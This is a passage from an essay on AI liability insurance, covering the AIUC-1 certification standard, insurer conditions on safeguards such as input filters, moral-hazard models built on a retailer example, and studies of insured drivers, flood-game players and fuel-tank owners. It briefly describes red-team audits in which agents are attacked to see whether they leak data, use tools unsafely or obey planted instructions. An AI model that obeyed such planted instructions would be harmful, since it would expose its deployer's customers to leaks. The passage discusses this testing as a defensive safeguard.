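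A fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, so Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, such as those from false statements and outages. This would remove much of the cover that buyers of AI insurance probably expect. It would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the retailer's own set-up caused an error.

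It is harder to establish which safeguards these insurers ask for than what their limits are. Beazley, another specialist insurer, asks a structured set of questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, while Munich Re relies on its own evaluation. Both approaches give a business a reason to have safeguards when it applies, but neither amounts to a promise to keep them on afterwards.

### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

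The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up where Trout works, has tied cover to safeguards most explicitly. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). It offers a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability insurance of up to $50 million per customer. According to CSIS, AIUC sells the insurance only to companies with AIUC-1 certification.

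The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists sample requirements, including tests before significant changes go live, controls against harmful or off-topic answers, continuous monitoring, and a system that alerts a person to high-risk output. For false statements, the standard calls for a filter that checks whether answers rest on real sources, and for citations that the user can see. The security part covers the kind of malicious instructions that the retailer's filter is meant to catch. However, human review of flagged output could miss a wrong refund that triggers no alert, so it is not quite the same as human approval of every refund above $200.

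AIUC-1 also requires the agent to reach set scores in tests. Trout and colleagues liken this to measuring a car's stopping distance instead of checking whether it has brakes. In their comparison of four AI standards, only AIUC-1 sets such scores. The others are ISO 42001 (from the International Organization for Standardization, not the insurance office), a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a security-focused scheme called STAR for AI. A business judged on test scores instead of a list of settings can replace a clumsy safeguard with a better one and still pass, although AIUC-1 also prescribes particular controls.

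PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* estimates that certification typically takes four to eight weeks. According to Schellman, a firm that performs the audits, AIUC first helps the company close gaps in its policies and technical controls. It then attacks the agent in realistic scenarios to see whether it makes false statements, leaks data, uses tools unsafely or obeys planted instructions. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

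Testing every three months is frequent for insurance, where an annual questionnaire is normal. A short lapse between two rounds of tests would still go unnoticed unless the monitoring that the standard requires recorded it and someone checked the records.

The best-known certified company is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. AiNews reported that it obtained its certificate and an insurance policy in February 2026, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks. LRQA, an assurance firm, also lists the software companies UiPath and Intercom as early adopters, and PowerToFly adds Cursor, which makes a coding assistant.

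All four sell AI products to other businesses. Large customers ask for proof of safety before they buy, so these companies have a reason to want the certificate apart from any insurance. ElevenLabs presented its certificate as a way to help companies deploy its agents with confidence. The insurance is a separate purchase that a certified company may skip, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Growth in certification therefore wouldn't show that insurance conditions were changing behaviour. A better test would be whether companies with both the certificate and the policy keep up their controls more reliably than companies with only the certificate.

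If the retailer rents a certified customer-service agent, the certificate covers the vendor's safeguards, but the retailer can still raise its own approval limit from $200 to $2,000. Insurance Journal (2025) described AIUC's insurance as meant for both vendors and their customers. For the condition to apply to a customer's own choices, the policy would have to specify what happens when the customer loosens the settings.

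AIUC also has a commercial interest at nearly every stage. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants to pass, runs the technical tests, and sells insurance to those who pass. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated paid their fees. AIUC's defence is that an insurer which certifies careless customers will have to pay their claims, which is reasonable to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. But ElevenLabs said that its certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite the cover, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. This suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk, and so have their own reason to check AIUC's work.

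### What the industry's own blueprint recommends

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the fullest plan for how AI insurance might work. Its 37 authors include staff of QBE, Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. Trout and several other authors work for AIUC, which they disclose where they compare AIUC-1 with its rivals. The authors argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past claims, so insurers should test each system and keep monitoring it.

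Before selling a policy, an insurer would ask how independently the agent acts, who oversees it, what filters and access limits it has, and whether the business keeps logs of incidents and near misses. It would also commission tests, including deliberate attempts to break the system. Trout and colleagues then propose a rough formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

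Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design, and the sector factor adjusts for the kind of business. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

Suppose the retailer's agent has 40,000 conversations a year, and an incident costing $50,000 happens once in 100,000 conversations. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. With a profit margin of 20 percent and the other factors set at 1, the premium is $25,000. A filter that halved the chance of an incident would cut the premium by $12,500 a year, far more than the $1,800 the filter cost in the earlier example. Actual discounts are likely to be smaller. The paper cites cyber insurers that take up to 25 percent off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers whose prices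 vary by up to about 40 percent depending on engineering inspections.

Unlike a condition of cover, a discount rewards the retailer for keeping the filter on whether or not anything goes wrong, and the finance department sees it on the bill. But if the insurer sets the price once a year, the retailer can collect the discount in January and switch off the filter in June. The paper therefore recommends monitoring after the sale, which it predicts will develop in two stages.

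Auditors could check each business often against a standard such as AIUC-1. A business that failed to fix a problem before the next audit would then face a higher premium or be refused renewal. A lapsed certificate could also give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

In the second stage, which is still only a proposal, developers and cloud companies would pass data about their customers to insurers. The data could include whether the developer's content filter was on, how often it blocked requests, and whether human approval steps were taking place as designed. An insurer could then see on the same day that the retailer's filter had been switched off. Breaches would be much more likely to be found than under most present policies, which seem to rely on questionnaires and occasional tests.

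The rest of the plan is mostly work for the industry and governments. Insurers would share data on incidents and agree on common definitions. Regulators would set a date for ending silent cover, and governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents. The authors think insurers could offer a single large business billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate on all this, though they concede that competition discourages insurers from cooperating.

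CSIS gives similar advice. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, a working group of federal and state officials to limit the breadth of exclusions, a government backstop for catastrophic losses, and licences for independent bodies that verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of those licensed bodies, sponsored the CSIS study, and one of its staff is an author of the AIUC-led plan. The two most detailed accounts of this market therefore both have ties to organisations that would gain if insurers demanded more verification. Those ties are a reason to be wary of their confident claims that verification would reduce harm, though they don't make the facts wrong. Connecticut may provide some evidence, since it has authorised up to five such bodies in a pilot from July 2027, which the state's university will evaluate.

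### A very small market

Nobody has published a reliable count of AI policies or the premiums that businesses pay for them. Trout and colleagues ask regulators to start collecting both, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance. They describe current AI policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* likewise finds that the few specialised policies are at an early stage and not widely available.

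Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, about a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest deployments would need. Armilla, one of these specialists, has between 11 and 100 employees, according to Lloyd's *Armilla AI*. OpenAI has the largest known cover of any developer, reportedly up to $300 million. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

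The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. Over 90 percent saw a need for cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Their answers concern cover in general, and buyers willing to pay more might still refuse a policy that required quarterly test attacks on their systems.

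Claims are rarer still. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers have therefore had few occasions to refuse an AI claim because a safeguard was off, so deployers have almost no precedent for judging whether their insurer would do so.

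## Economic models of when conditional cover changes behaviour

Because there have been so few AI claims, a retailer can only guess how likely its insurer is to discover a breach and refuse to pay. Economic models can show how high the retailer's estimate of that probability must be before a condition of cover changes its behaviour, and which facts about the retailer raise or lower that threshold.

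### Care that the insurer cannot see

In the standard model of moral hazard (Holmstrom 1979, *Moral hazard and observability*), one party to a contract takes an action that the other cannot see. In insurance, that action is taking care to prevent losses. The insurer sees the claim, but not whether the retailer ran its filter beforehand. If it could see that, it could offer full cover to a retailer that took care and penalise one that didn't. Since it can't, it has to leave part of each loss with the retailer. This gives the retailer a reason to be careful, but it still bears some of the risk it wanted to insure against.

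Holmstrom also showed that if care makes a claim less likely without changing its size, and the insurer is indifferent to risk, the best policy has a flat deductible, a fixed amount that the customer pays on every claim. A filter roughly meets the first condition, since a malicious message that gets through does much the same damage however many others the filter stopped.

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, separately analyses care that the insurer observes and care that it doesn't. Care required as a condition of cover falls somewhere in between. Before a claim, the insurer may have only a retailer's word that its AI filter is on, but afterwards it can ask for the logs.

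Incomplete logs are still useful. Holmstrom proved that any evidence about care, however noisy, can make both parties better off if it is free to collect and adds information beyond the loss itself. The insurer can also save money by investigating only after a bad outcome. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue write in a Cato Institute article that insurers accept most answers on application forms as true and look closely only at the forms of customers who later claim.

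Holmstrom notes that even a tiny chance of being checked makes people take care if an investigation always reveals the truth and the penalty can be as large as necessary. But an insurer can usually do no more than refuse the claim, so the chance of refusal has to be fairly high. The retailer's calculation shows how high.

### The retailer's sums

Suppose the retailer has grown, and a leak of its customers' addresses would now lead to a $5 million claim. The filter costs $40,000 a year in blocked orders and staff time, and it cuts the yearly chance of the claim from 3 percent to 1 percent. The retailer cares only about its average yearly cost. Its premium is the same with or without the filter, because the insurer sets it in January and doesn't check again. Let *q* be the chance that, after a claim, the insurer finds out that the filter was off and refuses to pay.

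| Cover | Yearly cost with the filter | Yearly cost without it | Does the retailer keep the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Full and unconditional | $40,000 | $0 | No |
| Conditional, any-breach rule | $40,000 | $150,000 × *q* | If *q* is above 27% |
| Conditional, causation rule | $40,000 | $100,000 × *q* | If *q* is above 40% |

The filter prevents an average of $100,000 a year in claims (2 percent of $5 million). An uninsured retailer keeps that saving, but if the retailer has unconditional cover, the insurer keeps it.

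Under the any-breach rule, a retailer without the filter faces a 3 percent chance of a claim and, if there is one, a chance *q* of paying it alone. It keeps the filter if *q* is above 40/150, or about 27 percent. Under the causation rule, the retailer stays covered for the third of those claims that would have got past the filter anyway. It has less to lose by going without the filter, so it keeps the filter only if *q* is above 40/100, or 40 percent.

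In general, let *c* be the yearly cost of the safeguard, *L* the size of the loss, *p*₁ the chance of a loss with the safeguard on and *p*₀ the chance with it off. The retailer keeps the safeguard in these cases:

- no cover: (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*
- any-breach rule: *q* > *c* ÷ (*p*₀ × *L*)
- causation rule: *q* > *c* ÷ ((*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*)

The retailer loses its cover only if the insurer finds the breach, then refuses to pay, and then wins the resulting dispute. If the chances of these three steps are 60, 70 and 80 percent in turn, *q* is about 34 percent. That is above the 27 percent needed under the any-breach rule but too low under the causation rule.

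The effect of the causation rule also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the policyholder must prove that the breach did not cause the loss, as in Australia, a retailer with no log of the fatal message loses cover for every claim, and the threshold falls back to 27 percent. If the insurer had to prove that the breach caused the loss, and could do so only half the time, it would have to find and act on 80 percent of breaches to have the same effect.

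The retailer switches abruptly from running no filter at a *q* of 26 percent to running one all year at 28 percent. In *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard*, Arnott and Stiglitz (1988) found that in more general models, too, a customer's effort can jump as the terms of the policy change, and can even fall where one would expect it to rise. A study that finds no response to a slightly stricter condition may therefore have looked at businesses far from their threshold.

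An any-breach condition can also make a business keep a safeguard that costs more than the claims it prevents. If the filter cost $120,000 a year, an uninsured retailer would drop it, because it prevents only $100,000 in claims. An insured retailer would keep it if *q* were above 80 percent, because the filter also preserves the retailer's cover for claims that no filter would stop. This would be wasteful if all the harm led to claims, but if only half of the people whose addresses leak sue, the filter prevents about $200,000 of harm and is worth having.

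Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, apply the same comparison to each action an AI agent takes. Under their approach, an action is reviewed by a person or confined to a test environment only when the expected saving in claims exceeds the extra cost. They tested this on the logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, using fixed rules to estimate losses. Controls chosen this way cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. By contrast, a policy that requires a person to approve every refund above $200 would make the retailer pay for many reviews that save less than they cost, which raises *c* and makes the retailer more likely to break the condition.

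### Changing one assumption at a time

**Few assets.** If the retailer has only $1 million to lose, a $5 million judgment bankrupts it and leaves the rest of the victims' compensation unpaid. Without the filter, its expected loss is at most $30,000 a year (3 percent of $1 million), even if the insurer discovers and acts on every breach. The filter costs $40,000, so no value of *q* makes it worth keeping. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

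Trout mentions a complication that the economist Randolph Beard pointed out. Care is slightly cheaper for a nearly insolvent firm, because some of the money it spends on care would otherwise have gone to its victims. In this example the discount is $400 a year (1 percent of $40,000), which makes no difference.

The any-breach rule can lead some fairly poor firms to run a filter that they would not run without insurance. An uninsured retailer needs at least $2 million in assets before the filter pays for itself, but a retailer with conditional cover needs only $1.33 million if the insurer is certain to refuse a claim after a breach.

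A retailer with $1.5 million in assets probably wouldn't buy the policy, though. With no insurance and no filter, it expects to lose $45,000 a year. Full cover would cost at least $50,000 in premiums, and the filter another $40,000. This is why Trout argues that judgment-proof firms will take out such cover only if the law requires it, although a large customer could also insist on it.

**Cover for a small part of the loss.** Suppose the policy pays only $500,000 of the $5 million. The retailer bears the other $4.5 million, and the filter saves it $90,000 a year on that part alone, so it keeps the filter whatever the insurer does. The condition adds at most $15,000 to this incentive. If *K* is the part of the loss that the policy covers, the any-breach test becomes:

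(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*L* − *K*) + *q* × *p*₀ × *K* > *c*

The first term is the retailer's own exposure and the second is the incentive the condition adds. In this example, the condition matters only if the policy covers more than $3 million of the loss. A developer's copyright indemnity is also narrow cover. If a filter helps against all of a deployer's risks, and copyright claims are a tenth of what the deployer stands to lose by running without it, the deployer probably keeps the filter on because of the other nine tenths.

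The same formula applies to a deductible. With a $500,000 deductible and the rest covered, the retailer keeps the filter if *q* is above 22 percent, compared with 27 percent without the deductible. A deductible above $2 million is enough by itself to make the retailer keep the filter.

Narrow cover has a different effect on a poor firm. A retailer with $1 million in assets and a $500,000 policy loses everything in a $5 million judgment whether or not the insurer pays, so the condition gives it no incentive to comply. That changes if the victims settle for whatever the policy pays, because the policy then saves the firm from bankruptcy and losing it would matter a great deal. Ben-Shahar and Logue report in their Cato Institute article that policy limits do tend to dictate settlements.

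The retailer's policy also requires human approval of large refunds, and somebody has already switched that off. Under the causation rule, this doesn't change the retailer's incentive to keep the filter on, because refund approval has nothing to do with leaked addresses. Under the any-breach rule, it strengthens or weakens that incentive, depending on how the insurer finds breaches.

If a single search of the logs reveals every breach, a second breach doesn't make refusal more likely. Once approval has lapsed, the retailer is already uninsured with probability *q*, so the filter saves it *q* × $100,000 instead of *q* × $150,000, and the threshold for keeping the filter rises from 27 to 40 percent. At a *q* of 30 percent, a retailer that had kept both safeguards would drop the filter as soon as approval lapsed.

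But if the insurer discovers each breach separately, a second one makes refusal more likely. With a 30 percent chance of discovery for each, the chance of losing cover rises to 51 percent, and the filter is worth $61,500 a year to the retailer, up from $45,000 before approval lapsed. The threshold falls to 18 percent. One lapse can therefore make the retailer either more careless or more careful. If it knows it has lost its cover, it behaves like any uninsured firm and, in this example, keeps the filter.

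**Mistakes.** An insurer might also refuse to pay a retailer that kept its filter on, perhaps because the retailer lost the records to prove it. If that happens in 20 percent of claims, complying is worth less, and the any-breach threshold rises from 27 to 33 percent. Unclear conditions probably have the same effect, since a retailer that can't tell whether it has complied gains less by trying to comply.

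The simple model leaves out accidental breaches, such as a software update that switches off the filter without anyone noticing. Because these can happen, the any-breach rule exposes even careful retailers to the $5 million loss they bought insurance to avoid. If every breach were deliberate, harsh penalties would do little damage, because a business that understood them would never incur them.

The causation rule is more lenient here, and Holmstrom's work partly supports it. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the loss is no evidence of how hard the farm workers worked, so the contract should not penalise them for it. This argument is weaker when the insurer has good logs, because it can then see directly whether the filter was on, and the cause of the loss adds no further evidence about the retailer's care.

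### When the developer must take care too

An insurer normally can't make the retailer's model safer, but the developer can. If the developer promises to pay for leaks, both it and the retailer can affect how often leaks occur. Economists call this double moral hazard. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, use it to explain why product warranties rarely cover the whole loss. A warranty gives the seller a reason to make a good product, but one that covered the whole loss would leave the buyer with no reason to be careful.

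Suppose the developer can spend $35,000 a year, for each customer like the retailer, on training its model to resist malicious messages. The training lowers the chance of a $5 million claim by one percentage point, with or without the retailer's filter. On average, the training therefore prevents $50,000 in claims and the filter prevents $100,000, so both are worth their cost.

If the retailer bears the whole loss, it runs the filter, but the developer skips the $35,000 training. If the developer bears the whole loss and attaches no conditions, it trains the model, but the retailer drops the filter. Splitting the loss can't make both safeguards worthwhile, because the retailer would have to bear at least 40 percent and the developer at least 70 percent, which adds up to 110 percent.

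A condition can solve this problem. The developer promises to pay the whole loss, but only if the filter was on. The developer then has good reason to train its model, and the retailer keeps the filter on as long as *q* is above 27 percent. This is the best economic argument for indemnities with safeguard conditions, and it applies to harms such as leaked addresses, for which the general-purpose developers currently offer no indemnity.

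The solution fails if the developer can often avoid paying. A developer that expects to refuse half of all claims saves only $25,000 by training its model, so it doesn't train it. Conditions that customers routinely break, or that nobody can interpret, make the developer less careful too.

A warranty's terms can also change over time. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988), the buyer can't readily see how well the seller made the product, and the seller can't see how carefully the buyer uses it. Under certain conditions, a warranty with different terms in two successive periods gives both of them exactly the right incentives. Changing terms might also suit AI agents, because a retailer keeps adding its own instructions and connections, so more of the risk comes to depend on its own choices.

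The legal scholar George Priest offered a simpler rule, known as the investment theory of warranties. In a market that works well, each loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For example, the seller covers manufacturing faults but excludes damage that the buyer could have avoided by looking after the product. This explains some of the developers' terms well, because the retailer decides which records its agent can open and can restrict that access far more cheaply than OpenAI or Google can. The theory doesn't explain as well why the developers exclude privacy claims entirely, since some leaks result from weaknesses in the model that only the developer can fix. The developers may have enough bargaining power to refuse to cover those claims.

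### Do insurers make their customers safer?

In the retailer's case, the condition only restored the level of care the retailer would have taken without insurance. Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers can usually raise care above that level.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can often get customers to take precautions. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer gains from every loss the customer avoids. Insurers also compete on price, so one that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

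Insurers may also know more than the people they insure. A retailer knows whether its filter is on but may know little about how much the filter reduces the chance of a claim. If it believed that the filter cut that chance from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, it would expect to save only $25,000 and would drop the filter even without insurance. An any-breach condition would persuade it to keep the filter if it thought *q* was above 53 percent, so insurance would lead it to take more care than it would uninsured.

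A premium that depends on whether the filter is on would give a business a more direct reason to keep it on than a condition does. In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums that vary with risk to a tax on risk. A business that finds a precaution unusually expensive can decline it and pay a higher premium, which is an advantage over a rule that treats everyone alike. But to set such a premium, the insurer has to know whether the filter is on throughout the year, while under a condition it needs to find out only after a claim.

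Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this view of insurers is much too optimistic. They regard reducing the carelessness that insurance creates as damage control, not regulation. They also doubt that insurers have much to gain from going further. As Trout summarises their argument, once an insurer has made a customer safer, competitors can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement.

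For example, an insurer might spend $150,000 on rebuilding the retailer's defences to cut expected claims by $100,000 a year. The insurer would need 18 months to recover the money, but the retailer can switch insurers after 12. This suggests that insurers will spend too little on learning which safeguards work and on checking whether customers use them. They could still impose conditions of cover, which cost almost nothing to write.

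Abraham and Schwarcz also say that deductibles should not count as a tool of regulation, because a deductible is merely the part of the loss that the customer has not insured. The formula for narrow cover is consistent with this view, since it counts the deductible as part of the retailer's own exposure. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have large effects near a threshold. The retailer's case supports this point, since at a *q* of 25 percent the retailer drops the filter with no deductible but keeps it with a deductible of $500,000.

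A more troubling objection is that insurers may not want risk to fall. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, point out that each insurer profits when its own customers have fewer losses this year, but insurers as a group need risk to continue, or nobody would buy insurance. They worry that insurers might even take steps that increase cyber risks. Abraham and Schwarcz, who are also critics of the optimistic view, dispute that insurers do this deliberately. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

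Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something was already making businesses too careless, such as a lack of assets, overconfidence or competition for customers. Even then, whether it reduces harm depends on how much effort the insurer puts into preventing it.

Trout expects insurers to work hardest for large commercial customers, because checking a business costs about the same whatever the size of its policy. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Specialised insurers also do better, especially mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders). But in a new market, insurers usually prefer to sell small policies, wait for claims and learn from them.

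The retailer does badly on nearly all of these points. It is a modest customer in a new market, and even the most generous specialist AI insurers offer limits well below $100 million. Its agent is most likely to harm the retailer's own shoppers, who may leave after a leak. Trout thinks insurance adds less in such cases because losing customers already punishes the business.

Trout predicts that a law requiring many developers and deployers to buy modest AI cover would do little for safety, and prefers requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes. This prediction is more credible because Trout's employer, AIUC, might well benefit from the broader law.

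A liability insurer also pays for successful claims rather than for harm itself, so it can save money by preventing leaks or by making them harder to prove. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers' lawyers sometimes helped to bury damaging findings. AI logs raise the same problem. If the filter was off, the insurer could learn this from the log, but so could a customer suing the retailer. The retailer and its insurer may therefore both prefer to keep fewer records.

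### What the sums take for granted

The most important unknown is *q*, and the retailer's belief about it matters more than its true value. If the engineer who controls the filter has never heard of the condition, they will act as if *q* were zero, however strict the insurer is. A finance director who has heard of a competitor losing its cover may greatly overestimate *q*. We therefore need evidence of both what insurers do after a breach and what deployers think insurers do.

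The models also treat the retailer as a single person who adds up all its costs. In practice, the filter's $40,000 cost may come out of the sales department's results, while an uninsured claim would fall on the whole company years later. A manager who expects to leave before then might drop the filter even at a high *q*, but a cautious director might keep it at a low *q* because a 1 percent chance of ruin is worse than its average cost suggests.

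The chances of a claim are also guesses, and the results are sensitive to them. If the chance without the filter were 2 percent instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 40 percent under the any-breach rule and 80 percent under the causation rule.

It is also hard to know what a business would have done without insurance. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers try to influence their customers, including pricing, advice and research. Conditions of cover fall under only one of the seven, contract design, so if insured businesses have better safeguards, the conditions may not be the reason. Reviewing Ben-Shahar and Logue's article for the online law journal Jotwell, Catherine Sharkey noted that their claims still needed empirical testing and probably held for only some kinds of insurance.

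Cost is easier to measure, and it affects how far evidence about one safeguard applies to another. With the same $5 million claim and the same chances, a setting that costs $2,000 a year needs a *q* of only 1.3 percent under the any-breach rule. A team that approves refunds by hand and costs $140,000 a year would need 93 percent, even if it prevented as many claims as the filter. Finding that insured companies keep cheap security settings on would therefore be weak evidence that deployers will keep paying people to supervise their agents.

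## Experiments and natural experiments on insured drivers, firms and doctors

Careful businesses may be more likely to buy AI insurance, so a survey showing that insured deployers run more filters than uninsured ones wouldn't show that insurance made them careful. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning insurance and its terms at random, or by finding a natural experiment, in which a change in the law or in an insurer's prices alters the terms for many people who didn't ask for it. The strongest studies follow students, drivers, doctors and the owners of petrol stations, so their results apply to AI deployers only as far as the situations are similar.

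### Flood insurance in the laboratory

Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020), in *Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance*, had 357 people, mostly students, play a flood game at the University of Amsterdam. Each participant earned play money, bought a virtual house worth 240,000 units and kept 75,000 units as savings. The game ran for 12 rounds at a time. The house had a known chance of flooding in each round, and a flood could cost up to 50,000 units. Participants could pay for flood-proofing, which reduced the damage in that round and every later one. They took home up to €7 of their final savings, and one participant, drawn by lot, could win up to €700.

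The software randomly left some participants uninsured and gave the others compulsory insurance. The premium equalled the average payout, and the deductible was 5, 15 or 20 percent of the damage. Some insured participants also got a premium discount proportional to the damage their flood-proofing would prevent. The table gives average spending on flood-proofing in the first round.

| Cover | 15% chance of flood, no discount | 15% chance, with discount | 3% chance, no discount | 3% chance, with discount |
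|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | 7,288 | – | 2,712 | – |
| 5% deductible | 3,471 | 8,967 | 1,793 | 3,550 |
| 15% deductible | 4,050 | 8,417 | 2,405 | 3,283 |
| 20% deductible | 5,421 | 9,233 | 2,727 | 3,850 |

When floods were likely, people with the smallest deductible spent less than half as much on protection as uninsured people did. Larger deductibles narrowed the gap, and insured people who could earn the discount spent more on average than the uninsured. Trout proposes comparing insured and uninsured people to judge whether insurance reduces harm, but Mol and colleagues tested the discount only against the same insurance without it. A cheap loan to spread the cost of flood-proofing made no difference.

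When floods were rare, insurance clearly affected spending on protection only with the 5 percent deductible, and even that effect was weak in the first round. This result is mildly encouraging for the retailer, whose risk of a $5 million leak was also 3 percent a year. The economic model predicted that the retailer would drop its filter if it had full, unconditional cover. In the game, people with a similar risk and a moderate deductible spent about as much on protection as uninsured people did, but neither group spent much.

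Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, found a similar result outside the laboratory. Their survey data from Germany and the United States showed no sign that insurance made households prepare less for disasters. One possible reason is that very cautious people both buy insurance and protect their homes. If so, a survey could miss a real effect of insurance, because they would have prepared even more without it. Mol and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the insurance themselves.

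The game still differs from the retailer's situation in ways that probably overstate how well insurance would work there. Participants could not remove flood-proofing once they had paid for it, so anyone who bought it in round one was protected until round twelve, whereas the retailer can turn its filter off in the first busy week of December. The software also calculated the discount from its own record of who had invested, so nobody could get it by falsely claiming to have done so.

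Flood-proofing also limits the damage from a flood without making floods less likely, while a filter makes leaks less likely. Mol and colleagues warn that people respond differently to these two kinds of protection, so results for one may not hold for the other. Among the retailer's options, a hard cap on the size of each refund is closer to flood-proofing than the filter is.

### A cyber insurance game

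A larger experiment tested what people do after buying both insurance and security. *Developing and Validating a Behavioural Model of Cyberinsurance Adoption* (2021) describes how 4,800 people in Germany, Spain, Poland and the UK each received 650 virtual coins and a warning that a cyberattack might reduce their final payment. In an online shop, they chose between basic and advanced security, and between no insurance, a basic policy and a premium one. They then had to use a website to register for a conference.

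The researchers scored how safely each person did this by checking the strength of the password, whether the person opened the privacy policy, how many optional personal details they gave, and whether they logged out. Careless participants were more likely to suffer an attack. The design therefore separated a safeguard people bought once from care they had to take while working, much as a retailer can buy a filter and then neglect its approvals.

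People who had bought more security also behaved more safely on the website. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* (Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that insured people behaved no more riskily than others. It probably reports on the same experiment, since it also had 4,800 participants in four countries.

Participants chose their own insurance, which weakens this evidence. An anxious person might buy the premium policy and also choose a long password. Even if insurance made that person slightly careless, they could still be safer than an uninsured person who never worried about attacks. The task was also short and logging out takes a second, so participants had far less reason to skip precautions than someone who approves refunds all through December.

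The researchers did control the pricing, making insurance cheaper for some participants if they had chosen better security and keeping the price the same for others. Gómez and colleagues found that linking price to security led to more rational decisions, meaning ones closer to what would leave the person best off on average. This doesn't show that people bought more security, because participants often bought more insurance and protection than made economic sense, and for some of them the more rational choice was to buy less.

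### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

A major American car insurer ran a scheme closer to the continuous monitoring some people propose for AI. It invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking, and beeped when a driver did something that would count against them. Customers who agreed got a small immediate discount, and their driving score then raised or lowered the price of every renewal.

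*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses an insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. During the first six months, drivers who completed the insurer's monitoring made about 0.014 fewer claims each than similar unmonitored drivers. For comparison, the average driver in the data made about 0.05 liability claims in six months.

Part of that gap existed because safer drivers were more willing to sign up. The rest came from changed behaviour, which Jin and Vasserman measured by following the same drivers after they stopped using the device. Their claims rose by 0.009 per driver, compared with the trend among drivers who had never used one. Changed behaviour therefore accounted for 64 percent of the gap, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have overstated the effect of monitoring by more than half.

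The device was in the car for only 142 days of the six months on average. Allowing for that, Jin and Vasserman estimate that people drove about 30 percent more safely while monitored. They also compared the two groups in later periods, when nobody had a device, and found no difference in trend. This makes it more likely that the end of monitoring caused the rise in claims.

The main weakness is that the insurer had no record of how these customers drove before they joined, so Jin and Vasserman could see driving get worse when monitoring stopped but not whether it had improved when monitoring started. The result also applies only to people who agreed to take part. About 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the monitoring, and those who refused may have been less able to change how they drove.

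The study also cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of being watched. The typical renewal discount was around 7 percent, or about $44 on the average six-month premium of $632. This is a modest reward for careful driving, although drivers could expect to receive it again at later renewals. Much of the change in driving may have come from the beeps and from knowing that every trip was being recorded.

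The improvement ended when the device was removed, but the discount continued. An AI premium set once a year carries the same risk. The car insurer could accept this because drivers with good scores went on making fewer claims than drivers with bad ones, even after monitoring ended. A one-off test of an AI system might likewise identify the better-run businesses without keeping any of them careful for the rest of the year.

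Careful driving was also not a condition of cover. The insurer handled monitored drivers' crash claims without regard to the monitoring data, and no driver risked losing cover by braking too hard. Drivers improved because of the price, the feedback or the feeling of being watched.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol station owners have more in common with AI deployers, since many are small businesses that could cause more damage than they could pay for. Their buried steel tanks rust and leak, and the petrol can reach drinking water. From the late 1980s, American federal rules required owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up, through either private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or a state fund.

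Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. Owners typically paid $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or rusting, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s Michigan's fund was insolvent, and the state closed it to new claims. From July 1995 every tank owner in Michigan had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

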